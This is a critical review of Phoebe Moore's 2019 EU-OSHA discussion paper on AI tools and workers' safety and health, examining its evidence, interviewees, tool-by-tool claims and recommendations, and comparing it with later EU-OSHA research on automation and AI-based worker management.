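# Phoebe Moore's work for EU-OSHA on AI tools and safety and health at work

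## The 2019 paper, its author and how it was made

*OSH and the Future of Work* (2019) is an 18-page discussion paper that the political economist Phoebe V. Moore wrote for the European Agency for Safety and Health at Work (EU-OSHA). It examines how artificial intelligence tools affect the occupational safety and health (OSH) of people who work with or under them. Moore covers hiring software, robots, chatbots, wearable devices and gig-work apps, and concludes that harm comes from how people introduce such tools, not from the technology itself.

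Moore based the paper on published work and conversations with experts. She collected no data of her own, such as survey responses or stress measurements. William Cockburn of EU-OSHA writes in an overview of the agency's work that its expert discussion papers are meant "to stimulate debate" (Cockburn (2021), in *OSH in the future*). The paper was out by 24 May 2019, when the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP listed it as new in *OSH, future of work and artificial intelligence* (2019).

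EU-OSHA published the paper to start a discussion, but some readers have treated it as more than that. The news service Agence Europe, in *OSHA strongly recommends that use of AI be supervised*, presented the advice as the agency's own, although the paper's wording is "the author recommends". EU-OSHA itself later named the paper among the main sources of a policy brief on AI. Because the paper has been used as evidence, it is worth examining what it is based on.

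EU-OSHA is an information agency that the EU set up in Bilbao in 1994. It is tripartite, meaning governments, employers and workers all help run it. Cockburn describes its job as increasing and spreading knowledge about safety and health at work. National authorities enforce the law, so EU-OSHA cannot inspect a factory, fine an employer or ban a machine. Neither its advice nor that of an author it hires is legally binding.

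### Psychosocial risk

Most of the harm that worries Moore is psychosocial. A psychosocial risk is a risk to mental or physical health from how work is designed, organised or managed, rather than from a chemical or an unguarded blade. In *AI Systems at Work*, a working paper of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, Karimova (2026) similarly defines it as anything in the design or management of work that makes work-related stress more likely.

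Hazards are features of the work, such as a fast pace, constant monitoring and the fear of losing one's job, while outcomes are what happens to the worker, such as stress, burnout and musculoskeletal disorders (damage to muscles, joints and backs). Evidence that a warehouse has installed monitoring software shows a hazard, but further evidence, such as sick-leave records or a health questionnaire, is needed to show that anyone got ill.

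Moore does not separate causes from effects, which need different evidence. Her chapter on workplaces opens with a list that mixes them, in which stress, discrimination, precariousness, musculoskeletal disorders, work intensification (more work, or faster work, in the same time) and job losses all "pose psychosocial risks".

In 1979 the American sociologist Robert Karasek published what is still the best-known explanation of why the same workload can hurt one person and not another. His demand-control model describes a job by its demands, meaning how much work there is and how fast it must be done, and by the worker's control. Control, which Karasek called decision latitude, is the worker's say over how to do the work, together with the chance to use skills. Karasek expected the most exhaustion and depression in "high-strain" jobs, which combine high demands with low control. He called jobs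 with high demands and high control "active"; these are tiring but often good for learning. Survey data from Sweden and the United States supported his predictions.

Two imaginary warehouse workers each pick 960 items in an eight-hour shift, one every 30 seconds. The first gets a list in the morning. She can start fast, group items from the same aisle, and slow down when her back starts to hurt. The second wears a headset that gives him the next item every 30 seconds. His workload is identical, but he cannot work ahead to allow for slower minutes, so a sore back or a blocked aisle makes him late, and the headset logs the delay on his record. The model predicts more strain in the second job.

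The headset's owner could instead have set it to wait until the worker asked for the next item. That choice more or less illustrates Moore's thesis. She does not cite Karasek, but one of her worries about cobots (collaborative robots, built to work close to people rather than behind a fence) is the same, namely whether the person or the machine sets the pace. Karasek's model covers less of her other concerns, such as job insecurity and discrimination, which can also make people ill but are not a matter of how much control someone has over their work from moment to moment.

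### The author

When the paper came out, Moore was an associate professor of political economy and technology at the University of Leicester's business school and a 2018-19 research fellow at the Weizenbaum Institute, a German centre for the study of the networked society. She had come to AI through research on self-tracking. According to the University of Essex, in *Counting what counts* (2026), one of her studies followed staff at a multinational company in Rotterdam as they tracked themselves and shared the data. Her book *The Quantified Self in Precarity* also covers self-tracking, including how it shifts responsibility for working conditions onto workers.

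The 2019 paper cites "Moore 2018a" for much of its general case against digital monitoring. This is *The threat of physical and psychosocial violence and harassment in digitalized work* (2018), a 40-page text that Moore wrote for the ILO. Like the 2019 paper, it was a discussion paper, written to inform the 2018 International Labour Conference, where delegates were working towards a new standard on violence and harassment. The University of Essex calls it a foundational document in the talks that led to that standard, ILO Convention No. 190, but the university is promoting its own professor, so the claim calls for some caution.

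For its most general claims about health, the EU-OSHA paper cites Moore's own 2018 discussion paper. She cites it for the statement that digitalised workplaces already show psychosocial risks, and again for the statement that monitoring may lead to micro-management, which she calls a prime cause of stress. This doesn't make the claims wrong, but a reader looking for a measurement has to go on to the sources behind the 2018 paper.

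Moore has been professor of management and the futures of work at Essex since 2 May 2022, according to the University of Essex's *Professor Phoebe Moore*, and a research associate at the Oxford Internet Institute since February 2026. The institute's profile, *Professor Phoebe V. Moore*, also describes her as a policy expert in two European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) task forces, one on AI standards and one on the EU's Machinery Regulation. Such task forces bring together trade unionists and specialists to comment on technical standards during drafting. ETUC (2025) describes their purpose as bringing "the direct perspective of workers" into that process. The AI standards are those the European Commission has requested under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence.

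Moore's sympathies are clear, and they suggest which problems she was most likely to look for, though they are not a reason to dismiss the paper. The list of people she interviewed suggests the same problems.

### Desk research and nine named interviews

Moore describes her method in one sentence, as desk-based research plus "a series of expert interviews". She does not explain how she searched the literature, how she chose the experts or what she asked them, but the footnotes of *OSH and the Future of Work* name nine people.

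| Interviewee | Position in the footnotes | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Maggie Dewhurst | Independent Workers Union of Great Britain | 2017 |
| Antje Utecht | Training and policy department, IG Metall (German metalworkers' union) | 16 October 2018 |
| Maike Pricelius | Project secretary, Better Work 2020, IG Metall | 12 October 2018 |
| Michael Bretschneider-Hagemes | Head of the Employees Liaison Office, KAN (German commission for safety and standardisation) | 18 September 2018 |
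| Sam Bradbrook | Specialist, Foresight Centre, UK Health and Safety Executive | September 2018 |
| Dietmar Reinert | Institute for Occupational Safety and Health of the German Social Accident Insurance; chairman of PEROSH, a network of such institutes | 13 September 2018 |
| Duncan Spencer | Head of advice and practice, Institution of Occupational Safety and Health (UK) | 15 October 2018 |
| Cathy O'Neil | Chief executive of ORCAA, a firm that audits algorithms | 14 October 2018 |
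| Rolf Jaeger | European Industrial Relations Intercultural Communication and Negotiation | 18 September 2018 |

Dewhurst, Utecht and Pricelius are trade unionists. Bretschneider-Hagemes, Bradbrook, Reinert and Spencer work for safety bodies, but Bretschneider-Hagemes heads an office that deals with employees' interests, so workers are a bit better represented than a simple count suggests. O'Neil and Jaeger are the independent experts. None of the nine appears as an employer that uses the tools or a company that sells them. O'Neil runs a business, but it checks other people's algorithms. Seven of the nine belong to German or British organisations, a narrow base for a paper addressed to the whole EU.

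One could defend this selection because unions and safety institutes hear about harm that vendors have reason not to mention. But employers and vendors know what data a system collects, which settings the customer switched on, and whether injuries went up or down after installation, while the others can only guess. Without them the paper may miss benefits, as well as hazards that nobody outside the company can see. Moore does include business views through desk research, drawing on surveys and reports from Deloitte, PwC and IBM. These firms sell advice or software for the changes they describe, so their figures are a poor substitute for an interview with a factory manager.

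If a safety specialist explains in an interview that a worker may end up keeping pace with a robot, that is decent evidence that informed people see a risk and have a plausible account of how it would arise. This is useful to an agency that wants to know where to look next. But interviews with nine selected experts can't show how common the problem is or how large the effect is, because the experts are not a sample of workplaces and the interviews don't measure effects. The IG Metall interviewees told Moore that stress tended to rise when companies brought in technology without enough training or dialogue. To test that, a researcher would have to measure stress before and after the technology was introduced, in companies that consulted their workers and in companies that didn't.

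The same gap affects the paper's central thesis, that the harm comes from how the technology is implemented rather than from the technology itself. Evidence for this would ideally show the same tool having different effects on health in two workplaces that introduced it differently, but the paper contains no such comparison. Moore acknowledges in her conclusion that there is "only nascent evidence" of risks and benefits. Seven years later, Karimova still found little systematic knowledge of how AI affects workers' health.

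### What the paper means by AI

Moore uses two definitions of artificial intelligence. The older one comes from the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshops, the American meetings that gave the field its name. In the proposal, the computer scientist John McCarthy and his colleagues set themselves the problem of making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. Moore uses this definition for general orientation but formally adopts the European Commission's from 2018. It covers systems that display intelligent behaviour by analysing their environment and acting, "with some degree of autonomy", to reach specific goals.

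Both definitions are broad, and neither gives a criterion for intelligent behaviour. The AI Act, which Karimova quotes, has a narrower definition, under which an AI system infers from the input it receives how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A rota program that applies a rule somebody typed in, such as "nobody works more than five days in a row", infers nothing and would probably not qualify. Moore says that not all people analytics (the use of data about individual workers to inform hiring, appraisal, promotion and dismissal) is strictly AI, and that not all gig-work algorithms are either, but she covers them anyway. That is reasonable if the subject is workers' health, since a rigid target is just as hard on workers when a simple program sets it. But a good part of the paper is about algorithmic management, which is the use of software to allocate,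 direct, monitor or rate work, whether or not the software uses AI.

She also distinguishes weak AI from strong or universal AI. Weak AI solves problems within one field, such as recognising images, and includes all the workplace tools she discusses. Universal AI, a term she takes from the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, would be a single agent that can learn to behave optimally in any environment, with skills that equal or exceed a person's. In 2019 Moore thought universal AI "increasingly likely" and advised against pursuing it. The division is now dated, because one language model can draft a letter, read a photograph and write a program, which is far more than weak AI in her sense but still not universal AI.

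### The foresight report of 2018

The paper followed a much larger project that EU-OSHA commissioned in March 2016. On 29 November 2018 the agency published the resulting 159-page report, *Foresight on new and emerging occupational safety and health risks*, by Stacey, Ellwood and colleagues (2018). EU-OSHA lists its expert discussion papers on digitalisation alongside this project, ahead of the research programme that began in 2020.

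Foresight here means thinking through several possible futures without predicting which one will happen. The team first scanned journals, technology sites and official publications, and listed 92 trends and drivers of change. They then interviewed 19 experts by telephone and ran a web survey on the list, which received 114 usable responses from 22 countries. A second round, meant to check the ranking, received only 11. From the most important trends, the team built four scenarios of work in 2025, called Evolution, Transformation, Exploitation and Fragmentation. The scenarios differ in how much economies grow and invest in technology and skills, and in how far the public, workers and governments accept and support the technology. Policy-makers and other experts worked through the scenarios in a series of workshops.

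Like Moore's paper, the scenarios by Stacey and colleagues are based on expert judgement, not measurement, and Stacey and colleagues state that they are not forecasts. Unlike Moore, they published their procedure, including the interview questions and the disappointing second round, so a reader can see how they got from opinions to conclusions.

In all four scenarios, the team expected psychosocial and organisational factors to become more important, and stress to rise as wearable devices make monitoring easier. They recommended involving workers when a company digitalises, and prevention through design, which means removing hazards while a system is still being designed. They also wrote that technology in itself is "neither good nor bad", and that the balance of good and bad effects depends on how people apply and manage it.

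The thesis about implementation had appeared in an EU-OSHA foresight report some months before Moore's paper. She added detail about particular tools, naming companies and products. The two publications should not be counted as independent sources, because Moore cites the foresight report, the EU-OSHA official Annick Starren helped manage both projects, and Moore interviewed one of the report's authors, Sam Bradbrook, about cobots and connected machines.

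## What the paper says about each tool, and on what evidence

In the main chapter of *OSH and the Future of Work*, Moore discusses five kinds of tool, from hiring software to the apps that direct couriers. The evidence varies a lot from tool to tool, and sometimes from one sentence to the next. A few claims rest on surveys or academic studies, several on a single interview, and quite a few have no source.

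### People analytics

People analytics software finds patterns in records about workers and uses them to predict what workers will do. According to Moore, the records can include keyboard clicks, websites visited, the content of emails and phone calls, GPS locations, tone of voice and movements around the office. For example, if most people who quit a company last year had started sending far fewer emails a month beforehand, the software may flag a current employee who has done the same as likely to leave.

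She sees some good in this, since managers could notice that morale is falling in one department, and workers with access to their own data could find out where to improve. Her first worry is bias, because an algorithm that learns from past decisions will tend to repeat them. If it learns from British pay records, which show women earning less than men, it will set women's pay lower. Cathy O'Neil, an algorithm auditor Moore interviewed, pointed out that a hiring algorithm has to discriminate, or at least select, because hiring itself does. But the selection has to suit the job. Moore cites a World Economic Forum report's warning that a company can go wrong by using one algorithm for two different problems, such as choosing a lab assistant with an algorithm that picks out extroverts for a call centre.

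Moore's second worry is stress. Workers may become anxious when managers judge them on data they can't see or contest, and people who suspect that the data will decide the next layoffs may overwork to improve their numbers. Stress matters more for health than bias does, but Moore gives less evidence for it. She cites the World Economic Forum and an academic book on bias, but bases her argument about stress on what workers would probably feel. Her next source, an interview with Michael Bretschneider-Hagemes, is mainly about consultation. He told her that works councils, which represent employees inside a company, often don't know what such software can do.

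Moore relies on consultancies for adoption figures. She writes that about 40% of HR functions in international companies use AI. Her source is PwC's *Artificial intelligence in HR*, which introduces the figure with "According to research", giving little idea of who was surveyed or what counted as AI. According to the HR association SHRM, a PwC survey of 599 HR and IT leaders found that 63% had not yet implemented AI in HR, so at most 37% had. The 40% figure may therefore not be far off for companies that answer surveys about HR technology, though these are probably keener on it than most. Moore's other headline figure, Deloitte's 71%, is the share of companies that call people analytics a high priority, not the share that use it.

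In her conclusion, Moore imagines employers giving people "worker scores". She compares these to a citizen score that she says the Chinese government "will soon" give each person and use in decisions about loans, jobs and travel visas. That claim about China is wrong. As Brookings' *China's Orwellian social credit score isn't real* explains, the social credit system puts people and companies on blacklists for specific, fairly serious offences such as fraud, and doesn't itself produce scores. MERICS's *China’s social credit score* adds that the system mostly concerns businesses and that its main blueprints never mentioned large-scale scoring of individuals. The mistake was common, and her worry about worker scores doesn't depend on it, but she gives no other example of such a score.

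### Filmed job interviews

Moore's most detailed example of people analytics is HireVue, an American company whose customers record applicants answering a fixed set of questions. Software can then score what the applicants say and how they look while saying it. This is meant to avoid the bias of interviewers who warm to people like themselves. Moore fears that if past managers preferred white men, the software will score white men's facial expressions higher. Her source is a *Business Insider* journalist who tried the product.

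Moore writes that over 600 companies use HireVue, including Nike, Unilever and "Atlantic Public Schools", which is probably Atlanta's school district. O'Brien (2021) reports in *Want a job?* that the district has used HireVue since 2014 but relies on 50 human recruiters to score the recordings. HireVue's chief executive told Kahn (2021, *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*) that only about 20% of customers used the automatic scoring. The number of HireVue customers therefore greatly overstates how many employers used AI to score applicants.

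HireVue later dropped visual analysis, the part of its tool that worried Moore most. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit, complained about HireVue to the US Federal Trade Commission. EPIC (2021) describes the tools in the complaint as unproven, invasive and prone to bias. HireVue (2021) said it had removed visual analysis from all new assessments in early 2020 because advances in language processing had made it redundant. Its chief data scientist told Kahn that non-verbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact. But O'Brien reports that the complaint quoted a HireVue executive as saying that facial expressions made up 10% to 30% of a candidate's score. If both figures are right, an applicant's facial expressions could change the score considerably while adding very little to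 its accuracy.

HireVue continued to score speech and word choice. It also hired O'Neil's own firm to audit one assessment, for early-career applicants, and the auditors mostly approved. However, they found that minority candidates more often gave very short answers, which the software had trouble scoring and disproportionately passed to human reviewers. Bias of the general kind Moore described also persists elsewhere. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, reports that it affected over 25% of Black applicants. So Moore was right to raise discrimination, but none of this evidence is about health, and most of the people it concerns are applicants rather than employees.

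### Cobots

Moore takes her account of cobot risks from *Emergent Risks to Workplace Safety* (Jansen, van der Beek and colleagues, 2018), which the Dutch research organisation TNO produced for the Dutch labour ministry. It is based on a literature search, interviews with eight specialists and a workshop. Unlike Moore, TNO's researchers spoke mainly to firms that make, install or use robots.

She draws three types of risk from their report. A cobot may collide with someone because it learned its behaviour in one situation and acts unpredictably in another. Intruders may reach its software through its internet connection. Finally, a sensor may degrade, or a person may do something unexpected in an unstructured place such as a building site. Moore calls this third type a risk "to the environment", but the passage she draws on describes surroundings that cause the software to go wrong.

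She adds two risks from interviews. Sam Bradbrook of the UK's Health and Safety Executive said people might have to work at the cobot's pace. Antje Utecht of the metalworkers' union IG Metall described workers who each look after one machine and receive its status alerts on a phone or home laptop, so that they feel obliged to respond outside working hours. Jansen and colleagues offer some support for the risk about pace. They note that automated guided vehicles (mobile robots that carry goods around a site) can take away a "rest factor" and bring a risk of "compulsive fast working". This is also specialists' opinion, though from a different group.

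The paper's clearest benefit also comes from Utecht. At a chemicals company that makes optical parts, one person had to sit still for hours at a time and look for faults in images of tiny chips. AI took over the task completely, which removed the eye strain and the musculoskeletal risk. We can accept this without measurements because the person no longer does the task. But the system that replaced the inspector isn't a cobot, and Moore doesn't tell us what happened to the inspector. If he or she lost the job, that is another of the risks on Moore's list.

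Moore also writes that Amazon has "100,000 AI-augmented cobots" and that they cut the time needed to train workers to less than two days. Amazon's *Bots by the numbers* gives the same number, but for drive units, which are flat 300-pound machines on wheels that carry stock to workers. These hardly fit the definition of a collaborative robot in OSHwiki, EU-OSHA's online encyclopaedia, which is a robot that shares a workspace with a person and works on a task with them at the same time. The label was confusing at the time, though. Jansen and colleagues exclude guided vehicles from their definition of a cobot, yet they list Amazon's machine among the cobots in one place and call it a guided vehicle in another. Amazon also used touchscreens and scanners to shorten the training.

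The label matters because the hazards differ. A worker who shares a bench with a robot arm risks being hit, while one whose stock is brought by a wheeled robot is more likely to lose the rest that came from walking between shelves.

### Chatbots

A chatbot in a call centre answers the simple questions and leaves staff with the harder ones. Moore presents this as a benefit, and it may be one, but she doesn't consider that a simple call can also be a short break. The risk she names is fear of losing one's job. She cites no source for that fear, but she does cite Jamie Woodcock's academic book on call centres to support her point that the work was already stressful. Employers in that industry record and measure an unusual amount of what their staff do.

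Sentiment analysis software searches the words in emails and calls for signs of a worker's mood, and other software can do something similar with faces. Moore suggests that employers could use this to notice fatigue and prevent overwork. They could just as easily use it to identify workers who sound bored. She doesn't ask whether the software identifies moods correctly, and HireVue's experience with faces gives some reason to doubt it.

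Moore misdescribes one of her examples, a chatbot named Nina that she says "insurance company Nuance" launched in 2017. Nuance sells customer-service software, and Nina is one of its products, as its *Intelligent self-service with Nina* shows. Opus Research's *Nuance Debuts Nina* (2012) dates the launch five years earlier. The confusion may have arisen because USAA, an early customer, sells insurance. The mistake doesn't affect her argument, but it suggests that nobody checked the examples very closely.

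### Wearables and tablets

The section on wearable devices opens with a five-year-old forecast, from a 2014 article in *Fortune*, that the market for industrial and healthcare wearables would grow from $21 million in 2013 to $9.2 billion by 2020. Moore then writes that devices such as a vibrating armband that Amazon patented in 2018 have replaced clipboards in warehouses. Many patented devices never reach a workplace, so the patent doesn't show that warehouses use the armband.

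Moore's main argument here concerns "lot size" manufacturing, in which a factory makes small custom orders instead of long runs of one product. Smart glasses or a tablet on the production line show the worker how to do each new task, which lasts only until the order is finished. She argues that this intensifies work because the company no longer needs people who already know the job, so it can put an unskilled worker on the task at once and keep the instructions coming. It also deskills workers because they move on before learning anything lasting, while the skilled part of the work goes to whoever writes the instructions.

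Bretschneider-Hagemes described the method to Moore. To support the point that such systems don't necessarily give workers more autonomy, Moore cites a 2018 discussion paper by Butollo, Jürgens and Krzywdzinski, researchers in Berlin. This is reasonable support for a possible effect, but Moore goes further and writes that lot size methods "have led to significant OSH risks". Establishing that would require a comparison of workers' skills and workloads with and without the glasses, and she cites none.

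### Gig platforms

On gig platforms, software matches workers with customers, and customers rate the workers. The ratings, together with the number of jobs a worker accepts, affect who gets more work. A driver whose rating falls too low may lose access to the app, which the platforms call deactivation. The ratings don't account for illness, childcare or a blocked road. Moore concludes that people therefore accept more work than is healthy and do it faster than is safe. O'Neil told her about watching Deliveroo couriers race past in the rain, working for a platform that rewards speed.

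This is algorithmic management, although the term appears only twice in the paper, once in Moore's report of a trade unionist's opinion and once in a quotation from the ILO. A reader who searched for the term would miss most of what she says on the subject.

The section has the best data in the paper and some of the weakest. Rani and Furrer, two ILO researchers, surveyed online gig workers in developing countries. They found that women spent about 25.8 hours a week on the platforms, 5.8 of them unpaid, and that 51% worked at night. The survey measured hours, not health, and only in countries outside the EU. The weaker evidence includes a driver's description of digital tools as a "mental whip", which comes from *Harper's* by way of another magazine. Moore also uses D'Cruz and Noronha's case study of Indian online workers to argue that such work dehumanises people. She reports none of the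 study's positive findings, though its title begins "Positives outweighing negatives".

Moore also names benefits, mainly flexible hours and identity checks. The Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi uses face recognition to confirm who is driving, but a man still logged in as his father one evening and killed a passenger later in the shift.

Moore writes that the pressure on delivery workers "has been proven to create OSH risks", but she cites no proof. In her conclusion she calls the evidence on AI at work "nascent", which is a much fairer description of what she had. She deserves credit for including this, since readers can use it to correct the stronger claims elsewhere.

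### Is it the tool or the way people use it?

Moore's thesis is that implementation, not technology, creates the risk. She states it early in the paper and again in the last paragraph. EUROGIP repeated the closing version almost word for word when it announced the paper. EU-OSHA also contrasts "poor implementation" with "good implementation" on its web page for *OSH and the Future of Work*.

This is convincing for some of the tools. The machine alerts that Utecht described would do much less harm if the company switched them off at the end of the shift. A factory could use its smart glasses to teach workers a trade instead of just how to complete a single order.

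The thesis is weaker when the tool's purpose is itself harmful. A delivery app that ranks couriers by speed and drops the slow ones is designed to put them under pressure. Training and consulting the couriers won't remove that pressure while the ranking remains. Moore herself describes a hiring algorithm that a company builds to screen out women who are likely to become pregnant, and it's hard to imagine a good way to implement that.

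The trade unionist Maggie Dewhurst, whom Moore interviewed, made the same objection. She said that digitalisation, automation and algorithmic management are "toxic" when companies combine them, and "designed to strip millions of folks of basic rights". Dewhurst speaks for one side and gives no evidence about anyone's motives, so her remark proves little. Moore introduces it with "Indeed", as though it supported her preceding statement that robots cause problems "if they are not implemented appropriately". This is odd, because Dewhurst was talking about how the tools are designed, not how they are implemented.

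Moore could reply that implementation includes designing a tool and deciding to buy it. Her thesis would then be true but uninformative, because people design and buy every tool, so any harm would count as bad implementation. If implementation means only what an employer does with a tool after buying it, the thesis is informative, but some of her own examples contradict it. The definition also affects who has to act. On the narrow meaning, employers can solve the problem with better training and more consultation. Otherwise designers have to act too, which is the idea behind prevention through design.

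### The recommendations

Moore's advice mostly fits the narrow meaning. She recommends:

- assistive and collaborative AI in preference to universal AI;
- appropriate training "at all points";
- consultation of workers whenever an employer brings in new technology;
- consistent checks, including by safety departments and authorities;
- a "human in command" approach, which leaves the final decision about work to people.

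She also tells business owners and governments to follow what standards bodies, regulators and trade unions are doing.

The recommendation to prefer assistive AI is the least helpful. No employer in 2019 was choosing between a tablet and universal AI, and Moore herself says that the tablet, which is about as assistive as a tool can be, deskills the worker who uses it. The advice on training is sounder and includes a sensible warning from Maike Pricelius of IG Metall, who told Moore that new skills are lost if the company has no plan for using them. Moore doesn't say how often anyone should carry out the checks, or what should happen when workers object to a tool during consultation.

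"Human in command" could mean several things. Moore summarises an ILO commission as holding that workplace decisions should never rely on data from algorithms. Taken literally, that would rule out people analytics, but in her conclusion she writes that AI can improve HR decisions if people stay fully involved. She seems to hold the second position.

She also believes that European law already requires it. Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Moore quotes this and infers that "workplace decisions cannot be made using automated processes alone". But Article 22(2), which she leaves out, lifts the ban in three cases:

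- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

An employer with 20,000 applications for one post could argue that it needs software to do the initial screening before it can offer anyone a contract. Where an employer relies on the contract or consent exception, Article 22(3) gives the applicant the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. This protects applicants, but less than Moore describes, because the software may lawfully reject them before any person has looked at their application, and they then have to ask for someone to look.

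## Literature reviews and expert papers in EU-OSHA's later programme

In 2020 EU-OSHA began a four-year research programme on digitalisation and commissioned much longer studies than Moore's. Rosen, Heinold and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced robotics, artificial intelligence and the automation of tasks*, list its five projects:

- advanced robotics and AI-based systems that automate tasks;
- worker management through AI-based systems;
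- online platform work;
- systems for monitoring workers' safety and health;
- remote and virtual work.

The programme split most of Moore's material between automation and worker management. Cobots and chatbots, which take over tasks, came under automation, while people analytics came under worker management. Gig platforms had a separate project, though Uber and Lyft drivers also appear in the worker management research. Some of her examples don't fit the division well. A tablet that shows a factory worker how to assemble each order takes over the skilled part of the job and also directs the worker.

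### Automation of tasks

Moore co-wrote at least two of the automation reports, both from 2022, with researchers at Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (BAuA). Annick Starren, who had helped manage the 2019 paper, was one of the project managers. The reports are therefore not an independent check on Moore's earlier work. But in the first report, she and her co-authors describe their method in enough detail for someone else to repeat it, which she did not do in the 2019 paper.

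Rosen and colleagues ran three systematic literature searches, on AI, human-robot interaction and the automation of tasks. They looked for reviews and meta-analyses rather than individual experiments, which covers a lot of ground but favours technology old enough for research on it to have been reviewed. They also sent a questionnaire about laws, policies and gaps to EU-OSHA's national contacts in 31 countries. Thirteen countries answered, and two more replied that they had no relevant policies or research. The team also interviewed seven experts by telephone or video.

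The review recorded the type of technology in each study and the sector, task and occupation it affected, but not health effects. It therefore mainly shows where robots and AI are in use, which the later reports could build on.

The project sorts work by task instead of by tool, because technology usually automates tasks rather than whole jobs. It separates physical from cognitive tasks, and also sorts tasks by whether the worker acts on a person, information or an object. For a nurse, comforting a patient is a person-related task, filling in the chart is information-related, and moving the bed is object-related. Software might take over the chart and leave the nurse the other two tasks. Sorting by task is more useful for judging health effects than Moore's list of tools, because it draws attention to what the worker still has to do.

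In *Cognitive automation*, Rosen, Donoghue and colleagues (2022) used this scheme to examine mental work. They considered information-related tasks the easiest to automate, but saw AI improving rapidly at person-related ones, especially in care. That judgement is now dated, since it assumes the "relatively narrow state of AI today".

Most of the risks Rosen and colleagues found are psychosocial, which they acknowledge is unsurprising in a report about mental tasks. One of these risks is job loss. Moore had cited no source for her claim that chatbots make call-centre staff fear for their jobs. Rosen and colleagues don't test that claim, but they point to a strong and repeatedly confirmed link between job insecurity and poor mental health. Fear of losing a job can therefore harm people who keep theirs. Experts disagree about how many jobs will be lost.

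They also expect deskilling, including "moral deskilling", in which people who leave moral decisions to software get worse at moral reasoning. They count retraining among the risks too, because the pressure to keep learning can cause stress and the training may not benefit the worker. They cite Kunst (2019), who found that skilled manufacturing workers had lost ground in pay and job opportunities since the 1950s despite their skills. Moore's 2019 paper had recommended training "at all points", which can still be good advice despite these risks.

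People get little benefit from a system they don't trust, but if they trust it too much, they stop checking its output and may forget how to check. The authors also worry about autonomy, because some systems make people follow a strict protocol that leaves little room for judgement. Loss of privacy can similarly affect how people work, since someone under constant monitoring may work harder than the contract requires for fear of discipline. Moore had made much the same argument about people analytics, and in both cases the argument is about what a worker might feel.

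The evidence on depersonalisation is weaker. The research on care is mostly about patients, whom sensors can reduce to a set of bodily readings. The authors "reasonably assume" that carers who respond to alerts, instead of assessing patients themselves, become alienated from their work. This is plausible, but they infer it from research on patients.

The benefit they found most often in the literature is relief from mental workload and stress. They add that few researchers have studied it in depth, and that workers may fill the freed time with new tasks. For example, a clerk whose software processes half of her forms has less work, unless her manager doubles the number of forms.

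### Worker management

EU-OSHA assigned the topic of AI-based worker management to a different team, from Tallinn University of Technology and the research firms Visionary Analytics and Kantar. In *Artificial intelligence for worker management*, Reinhold, Järvis and colleagues (2022) reviewed 138 papers, conducted 22 interviews and analysed EU-OSHA's survey of workplaces. Unlike Moore, they interviewed people who develop or advise on the software.

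Their subject is AI-based worker management (AIWM). An AIWM system gathers data on workers, often in real time, and feeds it into an AI model that makes management decisions or informs the people who make them. One of their sources for this definition is "EU-OSHA 2019", which their reference list identifies as Moore's paper. They also cite her paper for three claims about risk:

- constant monitoring increases exhaustion, stress, anxiety and fear of job loss;
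- loneliness and isolation can lead to anxiety;
- faulty data or software can make the other risks worse.

Reinhold and colleagues treat Moore's argument about monitoring as a finding. They write that research "reveals" these effects, but Moore had measured nothing, and for her general claims about stress she had cited her 2018 discussion paper. Their citation also names the agency instead of Moore, so a reader could easily mistake one expert's argument for an official result. They do cite two other works for the same claim. They rely even more on the 2018 foresight study, citing it more than ten times for risks such as burnout and low self-esteem, although it too was based on expert judgement.

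Many of Moore's worries reappear, usually with different examples.

| Risk | Moore's example | Example in Reinhold and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Work intensification | Tablets and smart glasses on production lines | Warehouse software that tracks order times, movements and breaks |
| Stress from monitoring | Managers who judge workers on data they can't see | A leader board that showed how fast Disney's laundry staff worked |
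| Discrimination | Hiring software that learns from past decisions | Software that makes assumptions based on gender, ethnicity or age |
| Unsafe haste | Deliveroo couriers racing in the rain | Workers who remove a machine's safety guard to save time |
| Deskilling | Instructions that are useful for only one order | Algorithmic direction in an Italian Amazon warehouse |

The report covers job control more fully than Moore, who had touched on it mainly when discussing the pace of cobots. It uses Karasek's demand-control model and the idea of a "margin of manoeuvre", which is a worker's freedom to meet a target in different ways without getting hurt.

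Another addition is isolation, because software that pushes people to produce more leaves them less time to talk to colleagues. If it replaces a supervisor, they also lose someone who could have helped. The authors also describe a power asymmetry, in which employers learn a great deal about workers while workers learn little about the system. Rankings and games can make this worse by turning colleagues into competitors, who are less likely to organise.

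The report omits cobot collisions and chatbots that threaten jobs, as one would expect in a report on management. It also omits Moore's citizen scores and her warning about universal AI, which is no loss. But it adds a doubtful risk, the electromagnetic fields of the 5G networks that such systems might need, while acknowledging that researchers disagree about whether these fields harm anyone.

The longer reference list doesn't always mean better evidence. Some of the strongest studies measure only the last step in a chain of causes. One five-year study of middle-aged and older adults, for example, found that loneliness predicted higher blood pressure. That doesn't show that management software makes people lonely, and the evidence for this earlier step is thinner. For instance, the paper says that Cater and Heikkilä "studied" drivers who had AI cameras in their vehicles, but the work it cites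 is an article in *Politico*.

Some of the evidence for benefits has a similar problem. In one Japanese office, workers moved around for about 35 minutes more a day after their employer introduced an AI monitoring system. The employer had also renovated the office, bought height-adjustable desks and let people choose where to work, so it's impossible to tell what the AI contributed. The interviewed experts thought such systems could do a lot for safety, but said that most organisations use them to raise productivity and profits.

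Reinhold and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers often fail to distinguish AI from simple rule-based software, so it isn't clear that some of the cases involved AI. Their search terms included "algorithmic management", which covers both. The report therefore can't show whether AI is worse for health than older software. Five of its nine recommendations concern further research or sharing knowledge with researchers, which seems about right given how little evidence the authors had.

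### Prevention through design

The report's main advice is prevention through design, which the foresight study had already recommended. Reinhold and colleagues want developers to consider workers' health from the research phase onwards and to involve workers at every stage. They also recommend asking why an employer is introducing a system, since the purpose may create a risk. They advise employers to repeat the risk assessment periodically, because a system that learns may become harmful after they install it.

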